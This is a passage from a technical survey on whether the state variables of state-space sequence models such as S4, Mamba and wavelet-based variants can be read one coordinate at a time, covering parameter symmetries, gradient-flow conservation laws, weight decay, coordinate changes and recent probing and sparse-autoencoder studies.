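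The data also differ. S4D-Real failed on images, sound and body signals, and Gu and Dao conjectured that complex poles help with such continuous signals while real ones suffice for text and DNA. When Ran-Milo and colleagues added selectivity to their own experiments, complex poles still helped on some tasks, but real poles did as well or better on others. Selectivity therefore explains part, but probably not all, of Mamba's success with real poles. The poles Mamba shares with LegS are of little help in interpreting its state. Mamba takes the decay rates without the eigenvectors that turned them into Legendre coefficients, so its sixteenth state variable is not the sixteenth coefficient of any expansion.

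### Wavelets and other designed states

Some designers have chosen a different description of the past. *SaFARi* (2025) extends the HiPPO construction from orthogonal polynomials to any frame, a set of functions that can represent every signal of interest but may contain more functions than necessary. (*Lag Operator SSMs* (2025) instead recovers the LegS matrix itself from a discrete-time construction.) Wavelets, short waves of various widths and positions, are the most developed alternative so far.

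In *W4S4*, Babaei, White and Baraniuk (2025) built S4 layers on the wavelet system from *WaLRUS* (2025). They report that its matrix, unlike the LegS matrix, has a well-conditioned diagonal form, so it needs no correction or perturbation. Because the wavelet frame is redundant, all decay rates beyond a certain number are exactly equal, which would leave the axes within that group arbitrary. These modes contribute nothing to the reconstruction of the input, so W4S4 drops them.

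With A and B fixed and only the output weights fitted, the wavelet system reproduced a signal 300 samples later with about a fifth of the squared error of LegS. In full networks, Babaei and colleagues kept A and B frozen throughout training. W4S4 still reached 88.6% on text classification with 215,000 parameters, while a trained S4 with 800,000 parameters reached 86.8%. On speech, W4S4 reached 94.4%, compared with 93.6% for S4. Because A and B never change, every state variable keeps its designed relation to the layer's input, which is unusual among layers that perform this well. In the diagonal coordinates, though, each variable is a mode of the system rather than the coefficient of a single wavelet.

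Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues (2026) addressed the meaning of single coordinates more directly in *WaveSSM*. A Legendre coefficient depends on the whole history, whereas a narrow wavelet's coefficient depends on a short stretch of it, so different coordinates can hold different periods of the past. They also prove that, for signals that are smooth except for a few jumps, wavelets need far fewer terms than polynomials to reach the same accuracy.

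Their wavelets overlap, and many become nearly linearly dependent as N grows, as the LegS modes do. Solozabal and colleagues fix this by changing coordinates. If the rows of F are the sampled wavelets and S = FF*, they replace F with S^(-1/2)F, whose rows are orthonormal. Of all orthonormal sets, this one is closest to the original wavelets in the least-squares sense, so much of the localization should remain wherever the overlaps were moderate.

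In a test of localized memory, models read 4,000 steps of noise with 2 to 20 marked windows and had to combine the windows' contents at the end. WaveSSM had roughly a tenth of the squared error of an S4 network of the same size. Solozabal and colleagues attribute this to windows occupying separate state coordinates, while in a HiPPO state all past inputs add up in the same vector. That explanation is incomplete, because past inputs add up in the WaveSSM state too. Both systems are linear with constant matrices, and the learned C could undo any invertible mixing of the coordinates. The advantage must come either from easier training or from the wavelets spanning functions of the past that the same number of polynomials do not.

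WaveSSM also beat S4 on heart recordings (0.942 against 0.934 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and on four of the six Long Range Arena tasks. Every version of WaveSSM failed on Path-X, the longest task, where S4 reaches 96%. S4 was also more accurate than WaveSSM when the test audio had half the original sampling rate.

WaveSSM runs in S4's diagonal-plus-low-rank form for speed, so its state is no longer in wavelet coordinates. Before training, reversing the initial change of basis recovers those coordinates and shows which stretch of the past each coefficient describes. The trained network's state variables are mixtures of wavelet coefficients, just as S4's are mixtures of Legendre coefficients.

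## Does a diagonal state matrix give a privileged basis?

Training removes the designed meaning of HiPPO and wavelet coordinates, except in layers that freeze A and B. Most of these layers keep A diagonal throughout training, however, and a researcher might hope that this alone makes single state variables worth reading. The hope rests on an argument in four steps:

1. A diagonal A leaves only the order and scale of the state variables free.
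2. The architecture therefore singles out these axes, as it does for neurons.
3. Axes that the architecture singles out tend to carry separate meanings.
4. Single state variables can therefore be interpreted.

The claim about order and scale is correct when the poles are distinct, as the section on modal form showed. The comparison with neurons is weaker, and so is the inference that special axes have separate meanings.

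### State variables and neurons

A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the symmetries of common components. The first five rows of the table come from that survey, and the last two restate results from earlier sections.

| Component | Changes of coordinates that leave the function unchanged |
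|---|---|
| Two linear layers in a row | any invertible matrix |
| Queries and keys in an attention head | any invertible matrix |
| Radial activation, which rescales a vector according to its length | rotations and reflections |
| tanh applied to each coordinate | reordering, changes of sign |
| ReLU applied to each coordinate | reordering, positive rescaling |
| State with unrestricted A | any invertible matrix |
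| State with diagonal A and distinct poles | reordering, nonzero rescaling |

In this table, a diagonal state looks much like a layer of ReLU neurons (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero), but the restriction has a different source in each case. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive 1 and -1 and the next layer adds their outputs, 1 and 0, to get 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees before the ReLU and rotate back afterwards, the ReLU receives 0 and -1.41, so both outputs are 0 and the sum is 0. The ReLU is a fixed function, so we can't adjust it to compensate for the rotation as we could a weight.

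The same rotation turns the running example, with A = diag(-1, -2) and B = C = (1, 1), into

A = [-1.5, -0.5; -0.5, -1.5], B = (1.41, 0), C = (1.41, 0)

and the kernel is still exp(-t) + exp(-2t). Here A is a weight and absorbs the rotation. A layer with a diagonal A cannot store the new matrix, but it would compute nothing different if it could. The diagonal constraint is a way of writing the system down, while a nonlinearity on each coordinate is part of the function.

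The kernel determines the modes up to order and scale, so a defender of the argument can reply that they are not arbitrary. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues cite theorems that, under certain conditions, the function of a tanh network determines its weights up to reordering and changes of sign. But the kernel also determines the balanced coordinates up to sign and the companion coordinates completely, so being recoverable from the kernel cannot be what makes axes meaningful. A system with a dense A also has exactly the same modes as its diagonal version. If modes are special, the dynamics make them so, and storing A as a diagonal matrix only saves the researcher an eigenvector calculation.

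### The pressure to separate features

The evidence that special axes acquire separate meanings, from the ResNet-50 experiment to the 2026 studies of language models, comes from units with a nonlinearity. It does not automatically apply to the modes of a state-space layer, because the layer's output is a plain sum over modes, and C can project the state onto any direction as easily as onto an axis.

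The modes differ only in how their states evolve over time, which could lead training to keep two features apart. Suppose, though, that a layer like S5 has two inputs, two outputs and two modes, and each output should be a fading copy of its own input, with both copies decaying at rate 1. One solution stores u₁ in the first mode and u₂ in the second. Another stores (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ - u₂)/√2. Both have the same kernel and the same total squared weight, so neither the data nor a penalty on large weights favours the separated version.

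If the second copy should instead decay at rate 2, two modes can produce the kernel only by storing the inputs separately. But mixing the inputs causes little error when the rates are close. With rates of 1 and 1.01, the mixed solution matches every entry of the kernel to within 0.002. There is therefore reason to store features in separate modes to the extent that the network must retain them for different lengths of time or at different frequencies. Features with the same memory requirements can share modes in any mixture.

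S4D is more restrictive still, because all the modes of one channel receive the same single number at each step. The modes differ only in how they weight the past values of that number. A label such as "average over the last 70 steps" can be right for a mode in S4D, but a label such as "mentions of a city" would have to describe the channel's input, which all its modes share. In S5 each mode has its own row of B and can take in its own mixture of features, so it is at least possible to label a mode by its content.

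### What gradient flow conserves

Training might still favour axes that the function does not. The clearest case is a layer in which every entry of A, B and C is a free weight, as in the dense linear networks that Orvieto and colleagues tested. Let G_A, G_B and G_C be the gradients of the loss with respect to A, B and C.

The loss depends on these matrices only through the kernel, so it has the same value at (TAT⁻¹, TB, CT⁻¹) for every invertible T. Take T = I + εS, where S is any matrix and ε is tiny. To first order, A changes by ε(SA - AS), B by εSB and C by -εCS. Because the loss does not change for any S, its derivatives must satisfy

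G_A Aᵀ - AᵀG_A + G_B Bᵀ - CᵀG_C = 0

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. It sets A' = -G_A, B' = -G_B and C' = -G_C, where the prime now stands for change over training time. Substituting these and adding the transpose of the equation gives

d/dt (AAᵀ - AᵀA + BBᵀ - CᵀC) = 0

so the matrix J = AAᵀ - AᵀA + BBᵀ - CᵀC keeps its initial value throughout training, whatever the data. Its jth diagonal entry has a simple meaning. It is the sum of squares of all weights that write to state variable j, from the input and from the previous state, minus the sum of squares of all weights that read it.

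Similar laws are well known for deep linear networks, which multiply an input by several weight matrices. Gradient flow conserves W_k W_kᵀ - W_(k+1)ᵀW_(k+1) for each pair of neighbouring layers. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) collects all the layers into one large matrix A and calls the law "conservation of non-normality", since AAᵀ - AᵀA is zero exactly when A is normal. The state-space version adds terms for B and C. It has a close precedent in quantum control, where *A Numerical Approach to Optimal Coherent Quantum LQG Controller Design* (2016) proves that gradient flow conserves the corresponding quantity for a quantum controller, but quantum mechanics restricts the coordinate changes to a smaller family, called symplectic.

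With 16 states, J has 136 independent entries because it is symmetric, whereas T has 256. The difference of 120 comes from rotations. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) explains such gaps. Every continuous symmetry gives a direction at each point in weight space along which the loss is flat, but it gives a conserved quantity only if these directions are the gradient of some function. In the paper's example of a two-layer linear network with 2-by-2 matrices, there are four independent symmetries but only three conservation laws, because the rotation does not give one. Likewise, for a symmetric S, the direction (SA - AS, SB, -CS) is the gradient of half the trace of SJ, but for an antisymmetric S, which generates a rotation, that trace is always zero.

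### Weight decay and norm-balanced realizations

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, here (μ/2)(|A|² + |B|² + |C|²), where |A|² is the sum of the squared entries of A. Each matrix then also shrinks at rate μ. Repeating the derivation with this extra term gives

J' = -2μJ

so J decays exponentially to zero. In plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 and μ = 0.05, about 37% of J would remain after 10,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 100,000.

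Changing coordinates by I + εS changes half the total squared norm by ε times the trace of SJ, to first order, so J is also zero exactly where no small change of coordinates can reduce the norm. Such a realization is called norm-balanced. Helmke (1993), in *Balanced Realizations for Linear-Systems*, developed a general theory of realizations that minimize a chosen function. Minimizing the sum of the traces of the two Gramians gives ordinary balancing, and minimizing the squared norm of the matrices gives norm balancing. Lindsey and Menon (2025), in *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network*, trace both cases to the Kempf-Ness theorem from geometry, which implies that every point with J = 0 is a true minimum and that all the minima for one kernel differ only by rotations and reflections (unitary matrices in the complex case).

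The table gives the figures for five realizations of the running example's kernel.

| Coordinates | Total squared norm | J |
|---|---|---|
| Modal, B = C = (1, 1) | 9 | 0 |
| Balanced | 9 | 0 |
| LegS | 14.3 | [-4.25, -0.43; -0.43, 5.92] |
| Controllable companion | 28 | [-12, -15; -15, 0] |
| Arbitrary, z₁ = 3x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = 2x₁ + x₂ | 60 | [20, 39; 39, 0] |

Without weight decay, gradient flow that starts from any of the last three can never end at either of the first two, even if it learns exactly this kernel. Weight decay removes this obstacle, but it penalizes the modal and balanced coordinates equally. Both have the smallest possible norm, as does every rotation between them, because A is symmetric and B has the same entries as C. *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets* (2022) proves that a rotation can turn any such system into an equivalent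 diagonal one.

An added rule can fix the remaining rotation, as ordinary balancing does by making the Gramians diagonal. At J = 0 the matrices AAᵀ + BBᵀ and AᵀA + CᵀC are equal, and rotating the state can make this common matrix diagonal. Training a neural network does not include this final rotation. In the running example, the rotation gives axes tilted about 17 degrees from the modal ones, while the balanced axes are tilted about 35 degrees in the opposite direction. Del Buono and Lopez (2002), in *Differential approaches for computing balanced realizations in control theory*, note that no algebraic method finds these diagonal norm-balanced realizations, so they use gradient flows instead. Helmke and Moore (1994), in *Balancing via Gradient Flows*, had already shown that flows over coordinate changes converge exponentially to balancing ones.

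Lindsey and Menon describe weight decay in deep linear networks as Occam's razor, because it leads to the simplest weights for a given overall function. Their flow, which lowers the norm while keeping that function fixed, likewise shrinks the conserved matrices exponentially. But this still leaves too much freedom for someone who wants to interpret single coordinates. With 16 states, the freedom to choose coordinates falls from 256 dimensions to 120, and the remaining changes of coordinates can still mix all the state variables.

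A symmetry argument extends this point to the whole training run. Suppose the initial entries of A, B and C are drawn independently from normal distributions with mean zero and one common variance per matrix. Rotating the state then does not change how likely any starting point is. Rotating the weights before a step of stochastic gradient descent, with or without weight decay, gives the same result as rotating them after it. Every rotation of a trained layer is therefore exactly as likely as the layer itself, so nothing distinguishes the seventh axis from any other direction. A HiPPO initialization breaks this symmetry, and any special axes after training then come from that initialization.

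### Weight decay with a diagonal A

When A is diagonal, T must be diagonal too. The derivation then gives only one conserved number per mode, B_j² - C_j², or |B_j|² - |C_j|² for a complex mode. Weight decay drives this number to zero, so each mode's write and read weights become equal in size. This fixes the mode's scale but leaves the phase of a complex mode free. In S5, a mode's row of B and its column of C become equal in length.

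This is useful for comparing sizes, but not for working out what a mode represents. Weight decay also affects which kernels the layer learns. For a given residue r_j = C_jB_j, the penalty (μ/2)(B_j² + C_j²) is smallest when both weights have size √|r_j|, where it equals μ|r_j|. Summed over modes, the penalty on squared weights therefore acts as a penalty on the absolute values of the residues, which is a standard way to make most coefficients zero.

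Weight decay on B and C therefore somewhat favours diagonal layers that use few modes, and it discourages large residues that cancel. The total is 2 for the running example but 200 for the earlier kernel with poles at -1 and -1.01, although the outputs of both are of order 1. This effect depends on the modal axes, unlike anything in the dense case, and is a reason to prefer the diagonal layer for interpretation. But even when a layer uses few modes, each mode need not have a single meaning. In the S5 example with two copies that decay at the same rate, the separated and mixed solutions have the same penalty.

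### Optimizers and recipes in use

These results assume gradient flow and equal weight decay on all the matrices, and real training departs from both assumptions. Each finite step changes J by a small amount proportional to the square of the learning rate. Zhao and colleagues report evidence that a network's imbalance decays exponentially under large learning rates, and a theoretical result that gradient noise biases weights with a rescaling symmetry toward balance. Some balancing may therefore happen without weight decay. The form of the law also depends on the optimizer. *Noether* (2021) derives a version for linear layers under Nesterov's accelerated method that involves the velocities and accelerations of the weights as well as their values.

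Adam, the usual optimizer for large networks, departs further from gradient flow. It divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. Without averaging, only the sign of each gradient remains, so all weights move at the same speed. If a single mode starts at B = 2 and C = 0.5 and its residue has to grow from 1 to 4, gradient flow keeps B² - C² at 3.75 and ends at B = 2.51 and C = 1.59. Sign steps instead keep B - C at 1.5 and end at B = 2.89 and C = 1.39.

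Adam also lacks the rotation symmetry of gradient descent, because the signs of a gradient's entries depend on the axes. It could therefore make the stored axes special even in a layer with a dense A, where neither the function nor plain gradient descent singles them out. In a diagonal layer the stored axes are the modes, so this is perhaps the best argument for expecting modes to acquire separate meanings. But it shows only that training treats the axes differently from other directions, and experiments are needed to determine how far this aligns features with them.

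The published S4 code applies no weight decay to A, B and Δ while leaving it on for C. In gradient flow, decay on C alone changes the equation to

J' = 2μCᵀC

This J does not tend to zero. In a diagonal layer, B_j² - C_j² grows for every mode that the output uses, because the optimizer can always reduce the penalty by making the state variable larger and its output weight smaller. The sizes of the state variables then depend partly on how long training lasted. Mamba's code likewise exempts A from the penalty, but not the weights that produce B and C.

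### Selective layers

In Mamba, Δ, B and C are nonlinear functions of the layer's input, but this does not privilege the state axes because they do not depend on the layer's state. Given the input, the state still follows a linear recurrence. No nonlinearity acts on a single state variable, unlike in COFFEE, which applies a sigmoid to each one. A fixed change of coordinates therefore leaves the layer's output unchanged if one adjusts the weights that produce B and C.

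Selectivity makes it easier for a mode to store information that the others don't. In S4D, all modes of a channel receive the same number at each step. In Mamba, each entry of B is a separate learned function of the current token, so the network can write a token to one mode and not to another, though it does not have to.

Mamba-2 shows most clearly that a state matrix can be diagonal without giving a privileged basis. All the state variables in one head share the same decay factor α_t, so the transition matrix is α_t I. This matrix is diagonal in every basis, since T(α_t I)T⁻¹ = α_t I for any invertible T, so the claim that only order and scale remain free does not hold here. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* treats B as supplying the keys of a form of attention and C as supplying the queries. Ordinary attention has the same freedom, as the table above shows, because one can apply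 any invertible matrix to the queries if one also adjusts the keys.

Mamba-2 nevertheless has some preferred axes. Its published code applies SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, to each entry of B and C before the recurrence. In general, the layer could not produce a mixture of two such entries with different weights. The preferred axes therefore come from a nonlinearity applied to each coordinate, as they do for neurons, and not from the diagonal recurrence.

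### Coordinates that move with the input

So far T has been constant. For systems whose matrices vary over time, Kalman allowed T to vary as well, provided that it is invertible and differentiable at every moment. With z = T(t)x the new state matrix is

T'T⁻¹ + TAT⁻¹

and Kalman called two systems related in this way algebraically equivalent, reserving "strictly equivalent" for a constant T. The extra term T'T⁻¹ can change the dynamics beyond recognition. Take x' = -x + u with output y = x and let T = exp(t). Then z' = exp(t) u and y = exp(-t) z. The decaying variable has become one that never changes without input, and the decay has moved into the output weight. With T = exp(2t), the new variable grows. Kalman pointed out that algebraic equivalence does not preserve stability unless both T and its inverse stay bounded.

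Kalman's paper also shows that the kernel of a time-varying system has a finite-dimensional realization exactly when it factors as P(t)Q(s), where s is the input time and t is the output time. The proof uses Q as the input matrix and P as the output matrix, and sets the state matrix to zero, so the state has no dynamics of its own and only adds up what it receives.

*Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* proves the corresponding result for selective layers. Write x_t = A_t x_(t-1) + B_t u_t and use the coordinates z_t = Q_t⁻¹x_t, where the matrix Q_t may depend on all inputs up to step t. The transition becomes Q_t⁻¹A_t Q_(t-1). If every A_t is invertible, one can choose Q_t as the product A_t A_(t-1)···A_0, and the transition is then the identity at every step:

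z_t = z_(t-1) + Q_t⁻¹B_t u_t, y_t = C_t Q_t z_t

Here is a case with one state variable, B_t = C_t = 1, an input of 1 at step 0 and no input afterwards.

| Step | Decay factor A_t | x_t | Q_t | z_t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 2 | 0.09 |

At step 2 the layer discards 90% of what it had stored. The fixed coordinate x reflects this loss, but z stays at 2 because the forgetting has moved into the output weight C_t Q_t, which depends on every earlier decay factor. With a constant change of basis, by contrast, the transformed A_t, B_t and C_t depend only on the current token if the originals do.

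This is why only fixed changes of basis are fair to compare. A claim such as "the seventh coordinate is large after a negation" makes sense only if the seventh axis is the same in every sentence. If the axes can change at each step, one can make the claim true or false at will. For any nonzero state x_t, some invertible Q_t turns it into (1, 0, ..., 0), so one could choose coordinates in which the state never changes and all the information is in the axes. Moving coordinates would also make almost every recurrent layer diagonal, by the same theorem, so asking whether a diagonal matrix privileges its axes would be meaningless.

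Moving coordinates do occur in practice. Mamba-3 rotates pairs of state variables by angles that depend on the input. To save computation, it can leave the rotations out of the recurrence and apply the accumulated angle when it writes to and reads from the state. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* shows that the two versions give the same output and that their states differ by a rotation that may depend on the entire input so far. In the parity task from the section on modal form, the answer in the fixed coordinates is the sign of a stored vector, which the rotations flip. In the moving coordinates the vector stays constant, and the answer is in the accumulated angle, which the program stores separately. A researcher who recorded only the moving state would wrongly conclude that the layer had not stored the parity.

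One fixed set of coordinates can make every transition diagonal only if the transitions meet the commuting condition from the section on modal form. Mamba's transitions meet this condition, but those of DeltaNet and RWKV-7 generally do not. If two transitions do not commute, sufficiently small changes to them will not make them commute.

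## Reading the states of trained models

Only experiments on trained models can show whether single state coordinates have meaning. These experiments record one of three vectors: the recurrent state x, the layer's output (x after multiplication by C and any later steps within the layer), or the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. In Mamba-130M, a language model with 24 layers, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token, while the recurrent state of a single layer has 24,576 (16 for each of 1,536 channels).

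Changing the state coordinates does not change the output or the residual stream. Any finding about either one therefore holds for every T, so it is not evidence for one set of state axes over another.

### A key-value table in Mamba's state

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) read the recurrent state itself in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*. In their associative recall task, a sequence lists key-value pairs such as A 6, B 3, C 7, then repeats the keys among random filler tokens, and the model has to give each key's value.

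They first removed parts of a one-layer Mamba to see which ones the task requires. The model had 64 features and 16 state variables per channel, and each 64-token sequence contained 16 pairs from a vocabulary of 128 tokens. Across five seeds, accuracy stayed at 100% without the decay factors, the gate or the activation function. It fell to 6%, the rate for guessing among the 16 stored values, without the short convolution that lets each step see the previous token. What remains is a linear layer:

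h_t = h_(t-1) + v_t B_tᵀ, y_t = h_t C_t

The state h_t is a matrix with one row per channel and one column per state variable. The column vector v_t describes the current and previous tokens. In the trained solution, B_t depends on the previous token, which is the key when the current token is its value, and C_t depends on the current token, which may be a query. The layer thus stores each value multiplied by a pattern for its key, and a query retrieves the values whose keys have a similar pattern.

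In trained linear models, the raw state looked random, with nonzero entries everywhere. Koren and colleagues multiplied it on one side by the C vectors for all tokens in the vocabulary and on the other by the weights that turn the layer's output into token scores. The result closely matched the true table of keys and values.

An example with two keys and one channel shows why this works. Suppose the patterns for the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the stored values are 5 and 7. The state is then (5, 7). In the coordinates z₁ = 3x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = 2x₁ + x₂, the state is (22, 17), and neither stored value appears in it. But the C vectors become (1, -1) and (-2, 3), and applying them to the state still gives 22 - 17 = 5 and -44 + 51 = 7. The decoded table is the same in all coordinates because each entry is the score the layer would give a value if a particular key came next.

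This is evidence against reading the state without B and C, but we can infer little from it about modal axes. The linear model has A = I, so all its modes share one pole and every basis is modal. The full Mamba has different poles, but it solved the task equally well without any decay, so the task did not require sorting information by time scale.

In a variant of the task, each key appeared several times with different values, and the model had to return the latest. The linear one-layer model did no better than guessing among those values. It has no decay to favour recent ones. A layer with decay could give the latest value the most weight, and its modal coordinates might then differ in a useful way.

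The study does count against expecting one coordinate per stored item. The ablation experiment used 64 possible keys and 16 state variables, so no fixed set of axes could give every key its own. Koren and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the probability of correct recall with N state variables, D features, F pairs and V tokens:

Φ(√(ND / (1.25F + N)) - √(2 ln V))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sizes above it gives about 99%. The formula contains the size of the state but nothing about its axes.

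### Learned directions in the state

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, looked for better directions in the recurrent state instead of using its stored axes. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with Gated DeltaNet layers. In these layers, each token adds a rank-1 matrix, the product of a key vector and a value vector, to the state. Young trained a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary entries, called atoms, are also rank-1 matrices, so that one atom can replace one update. The autoencoder was trained on the states from 5,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens each.

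In the head studied most closely, 316 of 2,048 atoms remained in use. Some have recognizable triggers. One responds to punctuation next to numerals in lists, and another to parts of newly introduced names. To test the atoms, Young replaced the model's update at a token with the strongest atom and let the model continue. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions across three layers, this changed the final prediction less than deleting the update did. At layer 9, the median change, measured as KL divergence, was 0.40 for the atom, 1.09 for deletion and 2.02 for a random atom of the same strength. An atom therefore captures some of an update but misses much of it.

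In Mamba-2-370M, the same test succeeded at 88.1% of positions, but steering generated text through the state failed. In the larger Qwen3.5-4B, replacement did no better than chance.

The learned atoms are also hard to reproduce. When Young retrained the autoencoder on the same model with different seeds, the number of atoms of each type stayed similar, but fewer than 1% of atoms had a close match (a cosine above 0.9). The atoms also depend on how the state coordinates are scaled, because the autoencoder minimizes squared error in those coordinates. Rewriting the state with one axis stretched tenfold makes errors along that axis count a hundred times as much, so the autoencoder may learn different atoms even though the layer computes the same function.

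### Layer outputs and the residual stream

Other recent studies of Mamba read vectors further downstream. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call their vector the hidden state of the state-space model, but the vector has 768 entries, the width of the residual stream. Young also classes the study among those that analyse vectors produced by a layer.

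They averaged this vector over the tokens of a text, weighted by each token's influence, and looked for entries that varied strongly between texts. In layer 20 of Mamba-130M, 668 of the 768 entries passed their threshold. For 435 of these, setting the entry alone to zero lowered next-token accuracy by at least 2%. They then multiplied those 435 entries by 5 and another 155, which had little effect, by 2. They report an average gain of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks.

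The selection is broad, keeping 87% of all entries, and the reported gains are not fully consistent. The text gives a 17.5% improvement on an instruction-following benchmark, but a table lists 72.5% accuracy there both with and without steering. Amplifying random entries instead lowered accuracy to 67%, so the choice of entries seems to matter. But because these are entries of an output vector, the result would be the same for any choice of state coordinates.

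In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) read the residual stream halfway through Mamba-130M and the small transformer Pythia-70M. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features for Mamba and used an existing one with 32,768 for Pythia. For each Mamba feature, they found the Pythia feature most often active on the same tokens in 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They scored each match by dividing the number of tokens on which both features were active by the number on which at least one was.

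The researchers call 99.98% of the Mamba features aligned because each one's best score exceeded 0.35. However, they chose this threshold after seeing that all scores lay between 0.23 and 0.41. They leave a comparison with random pairs to future work. Without it, the percentage is hard to interpret, since two unrelated features that are each active on 55% of tokens would score 0.38 by chance.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, report a clearer pattern in a nine-layer Mamba with 3.77 million parameters. The model had to track a random process with five hidden states, and its final-layer vectors formed five clusters according to which hidden state was most likely. These vectors are again outputs, not recurrent states. But the clusters would remain separate under any invertible linear map, so the finding does not rely on individual coordinates.

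### Comparisons of modal and balanced axes

No published study appears to compare modal, balanced and learned axes for interpreting the same trained layer. The closest is *Model order reduction of deep structured state-space models* (2024), in which Forgione, Mejari and Piga trained networks of six LRU layers, each with 100 states, to predict the vibrations of an F-16 aircraft. They then removed as many states as possible in modal or balanced coordinates while keeping the average loss of fit below 1%.

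The better choice of axes depended on the training penalty. Modal reduction worked best when training penalized the magnitudes of the poles, and balanced reduction worked best when it penalized the sum of the Hankel singular values. Each of these combinations removed 91 states, and all the networks predicted about equally well before reduction. Training can make either set of axes convenient for compression, which is a reason not to treat easy compression as evidence that the axes have meaning. The modal method ranked states only by the magnitude of their poles, without using their residues.

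*Laughing Hyena Distillery* (2023) reports errors for both kinds of reduction in one trained language model, but on different layers. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) proposes using Gramians for interpretation, but for ordinary feedforward networks. It linearizes the network around one input and treats the hidden activations as a state.

### Claims that hold in any coordinates

A researcher can also avoid choosing axes by making only claims that are true for every choice. For the running example, the table gives several quantities that do not depend on the axes, calculated in the original coordinates and in z₁ = 3x₁ + x₂, z₂ = 2x₁ + x₂.

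| Quantity | In x | In z |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | exp(-t) + exp(-2t) | the same |
| Poles and residues | -1 and -2, each with residue 1 | the same |
| Hankel singular values | 0.731 and 0.019 | the same |
| Line of the slow mode | multiples of (1, 0) | multiples of (3, 2) |
| Later output after adding that vector to the state | increases by exp(-t) | the same |

Schwerdtner and colleagues divide a fixed number of state variables among layers so that each layer keeps the same share of the sum of its Hankel singular values.

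Changing the coordinates changes the numbers that describe the slow mode's line, but not the states on it. Whether a feature occupies a three-dimensional subspace of the state therefore does not depend on the coordinates, and neither does the effect of adding a particular vector to the state. Removing a subspace also requires choosing what to keep, as the oblique projections in the LegS example showed.

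*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) argues for a similar approach to transformers. It treats the layers as time steps and uses a linear operator, which acts on functions of the residual stream, to describe how the stream changes from one layer to the next. The eigenvalues of this operator do not depend on the choice of basis, much like the poles of a linear system.

These quantities describe the whole layer well, but they don't show what the state contains at a particular token. Koren and colleagues found this by decoding the state with the layer's own weights. Another approach is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from the state.

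### Lee and Kondor on stable probes

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ask which kinds of probe give results that do not depend on the coordinates. They start with two language models that give identical scores to every token for every input. Let g and g* be the models' final hidden vectors, each of length d, and let W and W* be the matrices that turn them into scores, so that

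W*g* = Wg for every input

Assume that W and W* both have rank d and that the vectors g span all d dimensions. Then some matrix L satisfies LW* = I, and multiplying Wg = W*g* by L gives g* = Mg with M = LW. Substituting back gives W*M = W, and since W has rank d, M must be invertible. The two models' final vectors therefore differ only by a change of coordinates. If the readout also has biases, the vectors may also differ by a constant shift, which makes the change affine.

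Lee and Kondor conclude that a family of probes should be stable under affine changes of coordinates, meaning that for every probe in one set of coordinates, the family should contain one that gives the same outputs in any other. Linear probes with a constant term meet this condition, because w·x becomes (wT⁻¹)·z. They prove that if the probes form a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions, every nonzero stable family consists of all polynomials up to some fixed degree.

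Probes restricted to a few coordinates fail when the coordinates change. In a test with 64 dimensions, Lee and Kondor fitted a quadratic probe that used only 50 terms, then changed the coordinates while keeping the same choice of terms. R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the mean, fell to -18.3. The full quadratic probe, converted to the new coordinates, gave the same scores up to rounding error.

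Their theorem doesn't apply directly to a recurrent state, because C reduces a channel's n state variables to a single output at each step. In a constant minimal layer, however, the next n outputs without further input determine the state, because the observability matrix has rank n. Lee and Kondor's argument then gives z = Tx, as in Kalman's theorem. This requires the two layers to have the same kernel, but two networks can produce identical final scores with quite different layers. Lee and Kondor also note that the symmetries deeper in a network need not be exactly affine.

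The permitted changes of coordinates also depend on the layer. A layer without biases does not permit a shift z = Tx + b, because it cannot store the constant terms that the shift would add to the state and output equations. In modal form with distinct poles, the modes can only be reordered and rescaled, so a sparse probe still uses the same number of modes after the change. In selective layers, T may vary with the input, and a fixed linear probe on x can then become a probe on z whose weights change at every step.

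Even with a stable family, training may not find the same probe in all coordinates. A probe can read the Legendre coefficient x₉ of a ten-state LegS system with a single weight of 1. In modal coordinates, the same probe's weights are the coefficients of L₉, which are so large that the usual penalty on large weights would rule them out.

### When a claim needs axes

Some statements about single units cannot be replaced by coordinate-free claims. "Only three coordinates store the subject of the sentence" has no meaning until someone names the axes, and neither does a plan to switch off one unit. Sparseness in one example proves nothing, because one can always choose axes that produce it. Sparse claims are still possible under Lee and Kondor's theorem, but the choice of axes becomes part of the claim and needs its own evidence.

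Intervention can provide this evidence if it includes a control. Young compared each atom with deletion and with a random atom, which shows that the update's direction mattered, not just its presence. For modal or balanced axes, the matching control is a random direction in the same state space, scaled so that removing it does the same total damage to the output. If the chosen coordinate affects one kind of prediction and the random direction affects all kinds, that is some evidence that the axis is special. Matching the raw lengths of the two vectors instead would make the comparison depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

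### A comparison across seeds

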